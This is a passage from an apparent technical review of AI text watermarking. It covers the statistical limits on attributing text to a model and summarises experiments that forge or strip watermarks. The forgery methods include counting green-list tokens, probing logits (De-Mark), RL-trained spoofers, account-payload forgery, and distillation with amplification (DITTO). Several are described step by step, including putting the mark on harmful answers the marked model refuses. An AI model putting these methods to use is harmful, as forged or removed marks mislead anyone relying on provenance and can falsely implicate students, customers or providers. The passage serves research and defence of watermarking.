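If two models share a key, both favour the same words, so their scores can differ only to the extent that their freedom of word choice differs. In Aaronson's scheme, if the model gave the chosen token probability p, the chance that the token's random number r is below x is exactly x^(1/p), a formula that Zhou and colleagues restate. Nothing about the model except p affects the score. For example, a token chosen from two equally likely options adds 1.5 to the score on average, no matter which model chose it.

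Anthropic's 19 models may be in this position. Anthropic's explanation of the watermark refers to "our key" in the singular, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the models share one key.

There is a general limit on how well any test can separate two sources. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that models A and B write the text x. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

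where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the models write every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. For any test that tries to recognise model A's texts,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

A test can be described by the set of texts it attributes to A. Its true positive rate is the probability that A writes a text in the set, and its false positive rate is the probability that B does. The difference between these rates is largest when the set contains exactly the texts that A is more likely to write than B, and it then equals the total variation distance (TV) between A and B. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, used this standard result to study how well detectors can separate human from machine text, but it holds for any two sources. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*,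 expresses it as an error rate of ½(1 − TV) for the best possible test when both sources are equally likely.

For watermarks, P and Q have to be the probabilities given the key. Averaged over all possible keys, Aaronson's scheme produces each answer exactly as often as the unmarked model does, so the distance is zero and there is no difference for an outsider to detect. For the one key the provider uses, the distance between marked and unmarked text can be close to 1. But if two models' outputs are identically distributed given the key, no test on the output alone can tell them apart, however long the text. One example is a single model sold under two names with the same key.

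Similar models are not quite identical, so a long enough text can separate them. Suppose that 65% of model A's tokens are green and 66% of model B's, that tokens are independent, and that the test should err at most 5% of the time in each direction. That requires a distance of at least 0.90, while the colour of a single token gives only 0.01. In a text of T tokens, the green share varies around its expected value g with a standard deviation of √(g(1 − g)/T). The dividing line has to be 1.645 standard deviations from each model's rate, so

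T = (1.645 × (√(0.65 × 0.35) + √(0.66 × 0.34)) / 0.01)² ≈ 24,500

So it takes about 25,000 tokens, or over 18,000 English words, to tell the models apart. By the same calculation, it takes about 115 tokens to tell model A's text from unmarked text, which has a green rate of 50%. Identifying the model therefore takes about 200 times as much text as detecting the watermark, and many texts long enough for detection will be too short to show which model wrote them. If the models' green rates differed by five percentage points instead of one, about 950 tokens would be enough.

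The required length grows with the inverse square of the gap. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the same rate for the number of samples a detector needs in general. This rate applies when the difference is spread thinly over all the text, as it is here. If one model sometimes wrote a phrase that the other never would, a single occurrence would show which model wrote the text.

Telling models apart is harder with real texts than in the example, which assumes that the tester knows both green rates exactly. In practice, the rate also depends on the subject, the language and the sampling settings. OpenAI translated 500 prompts into all 24 official EU languages and measured how often it could detect textGrain in the answers. At a 1% false positive rate and before any adjustment of the mark's strength, detection ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish. Anthropic warns that six of its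 older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. A slightly low score might therefore come from the other model, a different subject or a lower temperature. With more text of the same kind, the tester could measure the score more precisely but still couldn't identify the cause.

### A forger who imitates one model with another

A forger who has learned part of a provider's pattern and writes with a different model can adjust how strongly that model favours the learned words, so the size of the score is no guide to which model wrote the text. (A model trained on marked text may pick up the mark without anyone intending it.)

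Aremu and colleagues compared two such forgers, each of which learned from 10,000 watermarked texts. One used the same model as the provider, Mistral 7B, and the other used the smaller Gemma 2B. A forgery counted as successful only if the detector accepted it and a separate check rated it as harmful. The Mistral forger succeeded 79% of the time and the Gemma forger 63%. Without the harmfulness requirement, success rates for both rose as high as 100%. The smaller model therefore seems to have been worse mainly at producing harmful content, not at imitating the watermark.

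The total variation limit applies here as well, with Q now describing the forger's output. If two models can both write a text but one is a thousand times more likely to do so, the text is good evidence of which one wrote it. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) argues that if one model can be made to imitate another's style, a given text is no evidence of which one wrote it, which is too strong as a general rule. That conclusion holds only if the imitation also matches how often the original model writes each text.

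Forgers usually have a reason not to imitate the provider's model that closely, because they often want text it would refuse to write. Such text looks suspicious, but only if the model reliably refuses these requests. Aremu and colleagues assume it does, but acknowledge that users can still trick many current models into answering.

### Evidence from outside the mark

The limit applies to the whole text, whereas a watermark detector measures only green tokens or their equivalent. Two models with identical watermark scores may still differ in vocabulary, formatting and phrasing, which other tests can use to tell them apart.

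Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recognise models by their writing, using 10,000 texts from each model. The classifier distinguished between ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was only 59.8% between four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing. The hardest two sizes to tell apart were the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, at 63.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the texts came from a single model using different random sampling methods, accuracy between any two methods was below 60% and sometimes exactly 50%.

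*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) later found the same pattern. Its classifier named the right model family for 80.4% of texts but the right model for only 49.6%. Style is therefore most useful for telling apart models from different companies, which usually have different watermark keys anyway, and least useful for telling apart models from the same family. Having several texts known to come from the same model would help. If a classifier is right 63.1% of the time and its errors are independent and equally common in both directions, a majority vote over about 37 texts reduces the error rate to 5%.

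A provider can also compare how likely each of its models was to write the text. This is the best possible test, but it requires access to both models and usually to the prompt. With Aaronson's scheme, a provider that has the key and the prompt could in principle rerun each model and see which one reproduces the text.

*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) describes a tool that uses a model's probabilities to attribute computer code without a watermark. The tool computes how probable each sample in a batch is under a candidate model, sorts the samples into groups of similar probability, and compares the groups with those from a fresh batch written by the candidate. With about 2,000 samples, it separated models such as DeepSeek-Coder and Stable-Code well, scoring a batch from the candidate higher than one from another model at least 90% of the time.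 But it tests only whether most of a large batch or very little of it came from the candidate, so it can't attribute a single document.

The most direct evidence is the provider's log. If each entry names the model, a match identifies the model even if it shares a key with another. But someone can plant an entry. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) describes a teacher who pastes a student's essay into a chatbot and asks for a paraphrase. The provider's log then contains a close copy, so a detector that searches the log for similar texts flags the student's original. This worked every time in the paper's experiments. If the log also kept the prompts, as Song and Shahabi propose, anyone who checked the full entry would find the student's essay in the teacher's request.

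## Experiments that forge text watermarks by learning the pattern

Unlike someone who edits a genuine marked answer, a forger who has learned part of the pattern can put the mark on any text, including text the model would refuse to write.

Sadasivan and colleagues first demonstrated this kind of forgery in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They attacked the original green-list scheme, in which the previous token alone determines the green list. They counted word pairs among 181 common words, according to *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A pair that appears unusually often in watermarked text probably ends in a green word. Sadasivan and colleagues then wrote a passage by hand that favoured such pairs, and the detector classified it as watermarked. The method was slow, and later researchers couldn't make it work on models trained to follow instructions.

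### Learning the green lists by counting

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated the whole process. Their forger knows which scheme the provider uses but not the key, can collect the model's answers, and has an open model to write with. The forger has no access to the detector and no unmarked text from the provider's model. In principle, the attack works like this:

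1. The forger collects marked answers and counts how often each token follows each context, meaning the few tokens before it.
2. The forger gives the same prompts to the open model, which adds no mark, and counts again.
3. For each token and context, the forger divides the first frequency by the second. A ratio r above 1 suggests that the token is green in that context.
4. The open model writes the forged text. At each position, the software raises every token's logit in proportion to its score, so the model prefers words that are probably green but still fit the sentence.

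The score is

s = min(r, c) / c if r ≥ 1, and s = 0 otherwise

where the cap c stops a few extreme ratios from dominating.

Counting works well because the mark changes word frequencies a lot. Jovanović and colleagues marked their texts with γ = 0.25 and δ = 4. Where green tokens would normally have a quarter of the probability, these settings make each green token about 3.8 times as likely and cut each red one to about 7% of its usual probability. A forger also needs only a small surplus of green tokens. In a text of 450 tokens, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 reports a mark at about 141 green tokens, or 31%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

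Long contexts make counting harder. The researchers collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens each, for a total of at most 24 million tokens. The word "the" appears about a million times in that much English, so the counts of what follows it are reliable. But a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion different three-token contexts, and most of them will appear once or never.

Their main target, a green-list variant called SelfHash, uses three previous tokens, but a weakness lets the forger avoid this problem. The software hashes those three tokens and the candidate for the next position. It then combines the smallest of the four hashes with the key and the candidate's own hash to determine whether the candidate is green. A token with a very small hash therefore nearly always provides the smallest hash, whatever its neighbours are, so the forger can use the much larger counts for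 that single token. When the researchers removed this shortcut from the attack, its success rate fell from about 80% to below 50%.

### Results on green-list schemes

The researchers watermarked the output of two open models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 13B, and used Mistral-7B as the forger's model. They counted a forgery as successful only if the detector accepted it as watermarked at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and GPT-4 gave it at least 6.5 out of 10 for style, consistency and accuracy. The table shows the range across both Llama-2 models for ordinary writing prompts and for harmful questions.

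| Scheme | What fixes the green list | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing (one list for all text) | 79–85% |
| Original scheme, red tokens banned | Previous token | 89–97% |
| Original scheme, green tokens favoured | Previous token | 82–96% |
| SelfHash | The candidate and one of four tokens | 81–87% |
| Sum | Three previous tokens together | 54–77% |

The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and about 10,000 worked nearly as well. After that, the forger can write any number of texts without more queries. One forged text is an email to the city of Berkeley requesting a refund for a basketball camp because it was boring. It scored z = 9.66, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10²¹ texts, and GPT-4 rated it 9 out of 10.

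The 13-billion-parameter Llama refused all of the harmful questions, while Mistral refused only 4%. The forger had learned the pattern from harmless news text, yet it could put the mark on harmful answers that the marked model would not have given. SelfHash forgeries succeeded about as often on these questions as on ordinary prompts.

The forger can also mark a text that already exists. Jovanović and colleagues had a paraphrasing model reword unmarked texts while favouring the tokens they thought were green, based on their counts. At an expected false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, at least 74% of these attempts succeeded on SelfHash and the original scheme. In principle, somebody could do this to a student's essay and then accuse the student of using the model.

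A forger with access to a detector that answers only yes or no almost always succeeds. When the forger wrote five versions of each text and used the detector to choose one, 98% to 100% of the chosen SelfHash texts passed both tests.

Drawing one of four keys at random for each answer helped the provider only a little. Forgeries of SelfHash still succeeded 68% of the time on writing prompts and 73% on harmful questions. The researchers suggest that the keys' patterns rarely cancel out in the forger's counts because they often appear in different contexts.

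Sum was the hardest to forge because changing any one of the three previous tokens changes its green list. The shortcut that works on SelfHash therefore fails, and the forger has to rely on exact three-token contexts it has rarely seen. With three other models in place of Mistral, forgeries of Sum succeeded only 22% to 58% of the time. Jovanović and colleagues add that they designed parts of their attack for SelfHash, so an attack designed for Sum would probably do better.

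The same property makes Sum's mark easy to remove, because changing one word alters the green lists for the next three positions. An ordinary paraphrasing program removed the mark in 71–92% of long Sum texts, but in at most 3% of SelfHash texts.

### SynthID-Text

Google's and Anthropic's watermarks don't belong to this family. With one fixed key, a scheme that leaves the average word probabilities unchanged still favours particular tokens in each context, and a forger who sees the same context often enough can find them. When they published their attack, Jovanović and colleagues thought such schemes might resist it, because it relies on changed frequencies.

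In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (December 2024), Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev tried the attack on SynthID-Text without adapting it. They ran Llama-2-7B with the published version of the watermark on their own computers and kept the earlier quality and false positive limits. With 30,000 queries, 4% of the forgeries succeeded, compared with over 80% for the green-list schemes.

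To find out why, they started from a green-list scheme and added the parts of SynthID-Text one at a time. Lengthening the context to four tokens lowered the attack's success rate to 15%. Replacing the green list with the knockout tournament lowered it to 9%, probably because the attack assumes that every favoured token gets the same boost, but the tournament boosts some much more than others. The last part, which leaves a word unmarked if its context has already appeared in the text, lowered it to 4%. A forger learns most from repeated contexts, and this rule removes the mark from many of them.

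Increasing the number of queries to 90,000 partly made up for this, raising the success rate to 15%. Those queries would cost about $126 at January 2024 prices. Even the 4% rate is 40 times the detector's false positive rate. A forger who could check texts against the detector would need about 25 attempts per success at 4%, and about 7 at 15%.

Forgery success also depended on the detector. Google's published software includes a Bayesian detector, which its user trains on human text and on marked answers from one particular model. This detector partly learns the model's style as well as the mark, so success fell to 5% for texts that the forger wrote with a different model. However, it offers a weaker guarantee about false positives.

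Two tests in 2026 also found SynthID-Text hard to forge by counting. Zhang and colleagues improved the attack by considering every combination of context positions that might matter and choosing the most promising one for each word. With 10,000 marked texts and a 1% false positive rate, the detector accepted 36% to 48% of their forgeries of a green-list mark, compared with 6% to 19% for the 2024 attack. But in their first SynthID-Text experiment, the forged texts scored only 0.505 on average, compared with 0.584 for genuine marked texts and about 0.5 for unmarked text.

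Carmona, Irureta and colleagues compared eight existing schemes in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (November 2026). They set every detector to a false positive rate of 5%, so a forger who has learned nothing should pass about 5% of the time. They also measured how much of its ability to tell marked from unmarked text each detector lost after the most damaging edit. The table shows results for six of the schemes on two open models, OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B.

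| Scheme | What the mark depends on | Forgeries accepted | Detection ability lost to editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing | 100% | 15–18% |
| Green list, short context | Previous token | 90–94% | 37–41% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 87–94% | 22–25% |
| Green list, long context | Several previous tokens | 5–7% | 80–93% |
| DiPmark | Several previous tokens | 8–9% | 91–92% |
| SynthID-Text | Several previous tokens | 6–9% | 66–68% |

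Schemes whose contexts recur often are easy to forge and hard to remove, and those with long contexts are the reverse. Two schemes that divide sentences into a few regions of meaning were easy both to forge and to remove. They were meant to avoid the tradeoff by basing the mark on meaning, which a paraphrase changes less than the words. Forgeries of their marks passed 96% to 99% of the time, since a forger sees every region repeatedly, and deleting all punctuation destroyed the marks.

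The evidence from Carmona and colleagues is too limited to support their conclusion that the type of mark providers use "cannot be forged". Their counting attacks used at most 12,000 marked texts, and in ETH Zurich's 2024 tests, success against SynthID-Text rose with the number of queries. *DITTO* (2025) reports that training a model on marked text, instead of counting words, also works against SynthID-Text.

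### What the forger can see

A forger who can see the model's token probabilities can create useful contexts instead of waiting for them to appear. De-Mark, an attack that Chen, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, queries the marked model with chosen prompts and compares how likely the model is to choose each candidate token. It then estimates which tokens the key makes more likely, and sometimes recovers settings of the scheme. An attacker can use these results to remove or forge the mark.

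*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a comparison of attacks, classifies them by whether the attacker needs to query the marked model during the attack, needs the original prompt, or needs the model's token probabilities. Of the five pattern-learning attacks it examines, three only remove marks and two can also forge them. Of those two, De-Mark needs all three kinds of access, while the counting attack of Jovanović and colleagues needs only a collection of marked text.

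Li and colleagues tested both forgers on four versions of the green-list mark, in which the previous one or three tokens determine the list and γ is 0.25 or 0.5. Each forger wrote 100 texts per version. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of De-Mark's texts, but only 47% to 64% were both accepted and rated at least 3 out of 5 for quality by an automatic judge. The detector accepted only 0% to 1% of the counting attack's texts, and none of those met the quality threshold. De-Mark used about 20,000 token queries and took over 11 hours per 100 texts.

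The only forger that worked in this test could see the probabilities, which a chatbot's ordinary users can't. Counting can still work. Carmona and colleagues used the same 2024 attack on the one-token green-list scheme and got 90% to 94% of forgeries accepted. The attack seems to have been badly matched to Li and colleagues' test. They used a weaker mark (δ = 2) than the original experiments, which makes the frequencies harder to tell apart. Their detector caught only 56% to 80% of genuine marked texts, and the counting attack's texts averaged about 2 out of 5 for quality.

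De-Mark's forgeries even passed more often than the genuine texts.

Li and colleagues tested forgery only on green-list marks. They tested SynthID-Text only for removal, so their results don't show whether De-Mark's approach would forge it.

### Forging from a hundred examples

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, reduced the number of examples to 100 pairs, each containing an unmarked text and the marked model's paraphrase of it. They used these to train a small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs with desired properties. The reward was higher for words that were more likely given the marked paraphrase than given the original, especially where many other words would also fit, and for output that preserved the meaning. The training needed neither the key nor the detector.

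The experiments covered six schemes, not including SynthID-Text. With a 4-billion-parameter model, between 36% and 62% of the rewritten texts passed the detector and stayed close to the original in meaning. The rate was highest for permute-and-flip, a scheme designed to leave average word probabilities unchanged. Simply training a model on 10,000 marked texts had achieved only 6% on that scheme.

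The model may not have learned the key's pattern in every case. After training on text marked with SWEET, a green-list scheme, it passed the permute-and-flip detector 47% of the time, although none of its training text carried that mark. After training on permute-and-flip, it passed the detector for another green-list scheme 52.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overlapping weaknesses in the schemes. But learning one secret pattern shouldn't help with an unrelated one, so the detectors may have reacted to something else in the rewritten texts, such as repeated phrases. The permute-and-flip result was also unstable, falling from about 61% with 100 pairs to 25% with 200.

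As a control, Carmona and colleagues had the same forger favour a random list of words instead of the list it had learned. Against the one-token green-list mark, the random list passed only 7% to 9% of the time, so the forger's success came from knowledge of the pattern. Against Unigram on OPT-1.3B, the learned list passed 97% of the time, but the random list also passed 43% of the time. A forger that keeps favouring the same words will repeat them, and if a few of them happen to be green, each repetition adds to the score.

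### Forging the name of a user

Some watermarks carry a payload, an embedded message that can identify the customer, and a forger who changes it can shift the blame from one customer to another. In *Pin It on Anyone*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) describe an attack that rewrites a marked text so that the decoder reads out an account identifier the attacker chose, while the meaning stays the same. The attacker needs several accounts with the provider and access to the model's logits, but not the watermark key. Batorski and colleagues tested the attack on five schemes and four models and report that, with enough accounts, it changed the message in almost all cases.

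They also derive upper and lower bounds on the chance of success, which depend on the number of accounts, the length of the message and features of the text. The attack needs logits, which limits it in much the same way as De-Mark. But if an attacker can get them, an account name in a watermark is weak evidence against the account's owner, even if the provider's model did write the original text.

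### From laboratory models to public services

The researchers nearly always used open models, ran them on their own computers and chose the keys themselves. This let them measure success exactly, but they also knew which scheme they were attacking and could collect as many answers as they wanted. A forger attacking a public service may not have these advantages. The provider can limit queries, block accounts that send thousands of similar prompts, and change its keys or settings.

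The ETH Zurich researchers found no reliable evidence of a watermark in the version of Gemini 1.5 that Google offered to software developers, consistent with Google's statement that it marked only the Gemini app and website. Because the app and website weren't suited to thousands of similar prompts, the researchers tested a local copy instead. Carmona and colleagues also used the published SynthID-Text, because Anthropic and OpenAI haven't made public the versions of their marks that they use. Their results therefore don't include a success rate for forging the marks of Claude or ChatGPT.

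The low success rates on SynthID-Text come from general attacks, and an attack designed around the tournament might do better. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) makes the same point about its own scheme: a test with the 2024 counting attack provides evidence only about that attack, and is little guide to how the scheme would fare against a forger who targets its design.

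These counting experiments also had small budgets, using at most 90,000 queries for any one collection. The ETH Zurich researchers left open whether ten times as many would make forging SynthID-Text practical. At the prices they used in January 2024, a million queries would cost about $1,400.

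## Experiments with models trained on watermarked output

Unlike counting words, training a model on watermarked text lets a forger learn the pattern without knowing which kind of watermark the provider uses, because language models learn which words tend to follow which as part of their training. Companies use distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher), to give a cheap model some of an expensive model's abilities. The student can also pick up the teacher's watermark.

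### How a student learns the mark

Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make each next token in the training text more probable. Suppose an unmarked teacher would produce two words equally often, and a green-list watermark with δ = 2 raises the green word to 88% and lowers the other to 12%. A student trained on many such examples will learn to give the green word a probability of about 88%. It will then produce that word more often than the other in its own text, although it runs no watermarking software and has no key.

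The student learns this preference only for contexts that appear in its training text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues point out in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that what a student learns in one context doesn't carry over to another, because the hash function gives each context an unrelated green list. How much of the watermark the student picks up therefore depends on how often contexts repeat, which depends on how many preceding tokens determine the green list.

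Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. They had the open model Llama 2 7B write 640,000 marked passages, about 164 million tokens, and trained an unmarked copy of the model on them. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so if one preceding token determines the green list, the copy gets about 5,000 examples per context on average. If two tokens determine it, there are about a billion possible contexts, and most never appear in the training data.

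The table shows the median p-value for texts of 200 tokens. Unmarked text would score about 0.5.

| Preceding tokens used | Green list: teacher | Green list: student | Aaronson's scheme: teacher | Aaronson's scheme: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | – | – |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | – | – |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 3 | – | – | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
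| 4 | – | – | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

Students also learned Aaronson's scheme, although it leaves the average word probabilities unchanged. The two-token result may look stronger than it is, because repeated phrases can inflate a watermark score. About 34% of the three-token sequences in that student's text were duplicates, compared with 3% for the model before training.

A longer context slows the learning but doesn't prevent it. In a variant where the student learned from the teacher's full token probabilities, five times as much training lowered the median p-value for the two-token green list from 0.1 to 0.012.

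### A student that answers what its teacher refuses

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a forger could use this effect to damage a provider's reputation. As the teacher, they used Llama 2-Chat 7B, which tends to refuse harmful requests, and applied a one-token green-list watermark to its output. They collected its answers, discarded the refusals, and trained another open model, Alpaca-7B, on the rest.

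They then asked both models toxic questions and had GPT-4 judge the responses. The student gave harmful answers 71% of the time, compared with 0% for the teacher and 80% for Alpaca before this training. The student's harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 and a median length of 593 tokens.

Whether that counts as a successful forgery depends on the detector's threshold. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would report a watermark in more than half of these answers. At the stricter threshold of z = 4, it would miss more than half, since the median p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a z of about 2.9. Shorter excerpts provide weaker evidence, with a median p-value of 0.04 for 200-token slices of the harmful answers. Gu and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept but conclude that nobody should use a watermark to blame a specific model for a text.

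### Strengthening the inherited mark

*DITTO* describes a way to isolate what the student learned and amplify it. In principle, it works like this:

1. The forger trains a small open model on the teacher's marked answers (10,000 samples in the main experiments).
2. The forger compares the model's logits before and after training, averaged over many contexts. Averaging cancels much of what the student learned about particular subjects, while the watermark's consistent preferences remain. The forger computes one average for all contexts and others for contexts that end in the same tokens.
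3. The untrained version of the model writes the forged text. At each position, the software multiplies the average difference by a strength α and adds it to the logits.

The forger needs neither the key nor the detector, and doesn't have to know which scheme the provider uses.

The table shows how often the detector accepted the texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, with α = 4.5. The 3-billion-parameter model learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and the 1-billion-parameter model from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. Dolly is a collection of everyday prompts.

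| Watermark | Forger's model | Task | Before training | After training | With amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 3 billion | Book reports | 9% | 34% | 70% |
| Green list | 3 billion | Dolly | 14% | 65% | 76% |
| Green list | 1 billion | Book reports | 8% | 93% | 99% |
| Green list | 1 billion | Dolly | 11% | 44% | 86% |
| SynthID-Text | 3 billion | Book reports | 9% | 11% | 13% |
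| SynthID-Text | 3 billion | Dolly | 6% | 43% | 84% |
| SynthID-Text | 1 billion | Book reports | 7% | 18% | 6% |
| SynthID-Text | 1 billion | Dolly | 15% | 38% | 87% |

SynthID-Text resisted the counting attacks fairly well, but amplification forged it more than 80% of the time on Dolly prompts. On book reports, amplification did little or no better than an unmarked model.

These success rates are probably somewhat too high. The detector accepted 6% to 15% of texts from models that had never trained on marked output, although its threshold should have let through only 1%. The paper also reports two different success rates for the larger model on Dolly prompts with the green-list watermark, 93% in its main results and 76% elsewhere.

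Forgery was harder when the teacher came from a different model family. With GPT-OSS 20B or Phi-4 14B as the teacher, between 43% and 55% of the forgeries passed on Dolly prompts. Reducing the training set from 10,000 samples to 4,000 also lowered the success rate, from 70% to 49%.

The strength α works much like δ in the green-list scheme. For book reports by the 3-billion-parameter model, raising α from 2.5 to 4.5 increased the success rate from 26% to 70%, but at 5 the rate fell to 61%. The researchers measured the loss of quality by perplexity, which is high when another model assigns the text a low probability. Perplexity was 3.0 for the unmarked model, rose to 4.5 at α = 4 and fell to 3.8 at α = 5. For the smaller model, it fell from 3.8 to 2.3 as α increased from 2.5 to 5.

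The researchers conclude that a forger can strengthen the watermark without a clear loss of quality. Perplexity is poor evidence for this, because repetitive text also has low perplexity. One of the paper's sample forgeries describes *Great Expectations* as an adaptation of a fairy tale about a millionaire and a genius, and another describes Ishmael as the captain of the *Pequod*. Models this small make such mistakes even without a watermark, so the samples don't show whether strengthening it lowers quality.

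*Unified attacks to large language model watermarks* (2025) takes a similar approach. It amplifies the inherited watermark by comparing the student with a weakly marked model, then trains a second student on the resulting text. The second student's weights then contain the stronger watermark.

### The same effect as evidence of distillation

A provider can use the inherited watermark to show that somebody trained a model on its output. Sander and colleagues call this tendency to leave traces in a student model "radioactivity", a term from earlier work on images. They had Llama-2-chat 7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in total, and watermarked the text with a two-token green list. They then trained the older Llama-1 7B on mixtures of this text and unmarked text.

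The ordinary detector was ineffective on the student's answers because the remaining signal was too weak. Sander and colleagues therefore fed marked text from the teacher into the student and checked whether the student's predictions for the next token tended to be green. This concentrates the test on contexts that are likely to have appeared in the student's training text. With 225,000 scored tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was marked and the researchers didn't have that text. This test requires the student's weights. When the researchers had access only to the student's answers, they needed at least 10% marked training text and about 1.5 million generated tokens.

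This test can produce very convincing false accusations if done carelessly. When the testers scored each combination of context and next token only once but kept contexts that also appeared in the marked prompts, the average p-value for a student that had never trained on marked text was below 10⁻³⁰. When they also excluded those contexts, it was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on TextSeal, a text watermark developed at Meta. It is a version of Aaronson's scheme that switches at random between two keys, so that the same prompt can produce different answers. A 14-billion-parameter teacher wrote watermarked solutions to maths problems. The three preceding tokens determined the watermark's pattern at each token. Training a 3-billion-parameter student on 2,352 of these solutions raised its score on a maths test from 64.5% to 79.9%. The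 watermark was detected in the student with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. SynthID-Text, tested with the same context length, was also clearly detectable.

This evidence is extremely strong, but the researchers had unusually good access. They had the student's weights and the exact text it had trained on, and they scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens per watermark. A provider that suspects a competitor of training on its output will often have only the competitor's public answers.

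In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case on 1,200 students for each context length, using about a million tokens of output per student. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, counting favoured tokens identified 29% of the students when one preceding token determined the pattern, 12% with two, and 1.3% with three.

Their own method did much better, identifying 79%, 66% and 45%. For any collection of text, it computes the direction in which training on that text would move the weights of a small unmarked model. It removes the directions that text from unmarked models has in common, then compares what is left of the suspect's direction with directions computed from the teacher's text. It makes this comparison for the teacher's real key and 999 decoy keys, so if the suspect had nothing to do with the real key, that key would rank first in only about 1 in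 1,000 tests.

### Proof of copying and proof of origin

In a September 2026 joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models to train their own. The accusation is about copied abilities and is not evidence that any of the companies' models carries a watermark.

If a provider proved that a competitor's model had inherited its watermark, it would also show that watermarked text found on the web might have come from the competitor's model. The competitor could have copied the watermark unintentionally, by training on the provider's outputs to improve its model's maths or on web pages that happened to contain watermarked text. Its customers could then unknowingly publish text with the provider's watermark.

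The detector would be working correctly in such a case, because the student's text depends on the key through the training data. If the student imitated the marked teacher perfectly, no test could tell their texts apart, because of the total variation limit. Real students imitate less exactly, and there are several reasons to think accidental inheritance will rarely cause a wrong attribution.

The inherited signal is usually weaker than the original. In the one-token experiment of Gu and colleagues, 200-token texts had a median p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ when they came from the teacher and 8 × 10⁻⁷ when they came from the student. Both medians pass the usual threshold of z = 4. A provider could set a stricter threshold between them, but that would also reject genuine texts that are short or edited, and it wouldn't stop a deliberate forger. In one *DITTO* experiment, the forged book reports had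 a stronger signal than the genuine ones, with a median p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ compared with 3 × 10⁻⁷.

For watermarks that use longer contexts, a single text from a student contains almost no signal. The TextSeal result corresponds to a z of about 22 over roughly two million tokens. Because z grows with the square root of the length, the same signal in a 500-token text would give an expected z of about 0.35. The student's ordinary writing would probably show even less, since many of its contexts would be new. A provider could have overwhelming evidence that a competitor copied its model even if nearly every individual text from the competitor's model looked unmarked.

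This makes the conflict much less serious for long contexts than for short ones. Chang and colleagues' method recovers some of the lost evidence of distillation by pooling a million tokens, without making any single text more likely to pass the ordinary detector.

But the experiments with long contexts used small training sets. Chang and colleagues trained each student model on 1,900 solutions, whereas a large distillation campaign may collect billions of tokens and repeat many more contexts. Gu and colleagues found that the inherited watermark grew stronger as training data and steps increased, with no sign of levelling off. It is still unknown how strong a long-context watermark would become at that scale.

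Further training also weakens the inherited watermark. Gu and colleagues found that training their students on ordinary web text removed it. But when Sander and colleagues trained a student further on human-written text, the p-value rose only from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence of the watermark.

Chang and colleagues found that the watermark remained detectable after the students were trained further with reinforcement learning. When the students were instead trained further on unmarked reasoning examples, the detection method did no better than chance on their answers. A test with access to the weights and the original training text still identified between 92% and 99% of these students at a 5% false positive rate.

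Fading makes accidental misattribution less likely, but it also removes evidence that the provider might want. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a student can acquire a teacher's abilities without its watermark, so the absence of a watermark doesn't prove that a company didn't copy a model. A forger who wants the watermark has no reason to continue training until it fades.

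Students are also harder to identify from text on subjects they weren't trained on. Chang and colleagues trained their students on maths. With a three-token context and a 5% false positive rate, their method identified 95% of the students from new maths answers, but only 8% from code and 4% from ordinary conversation.

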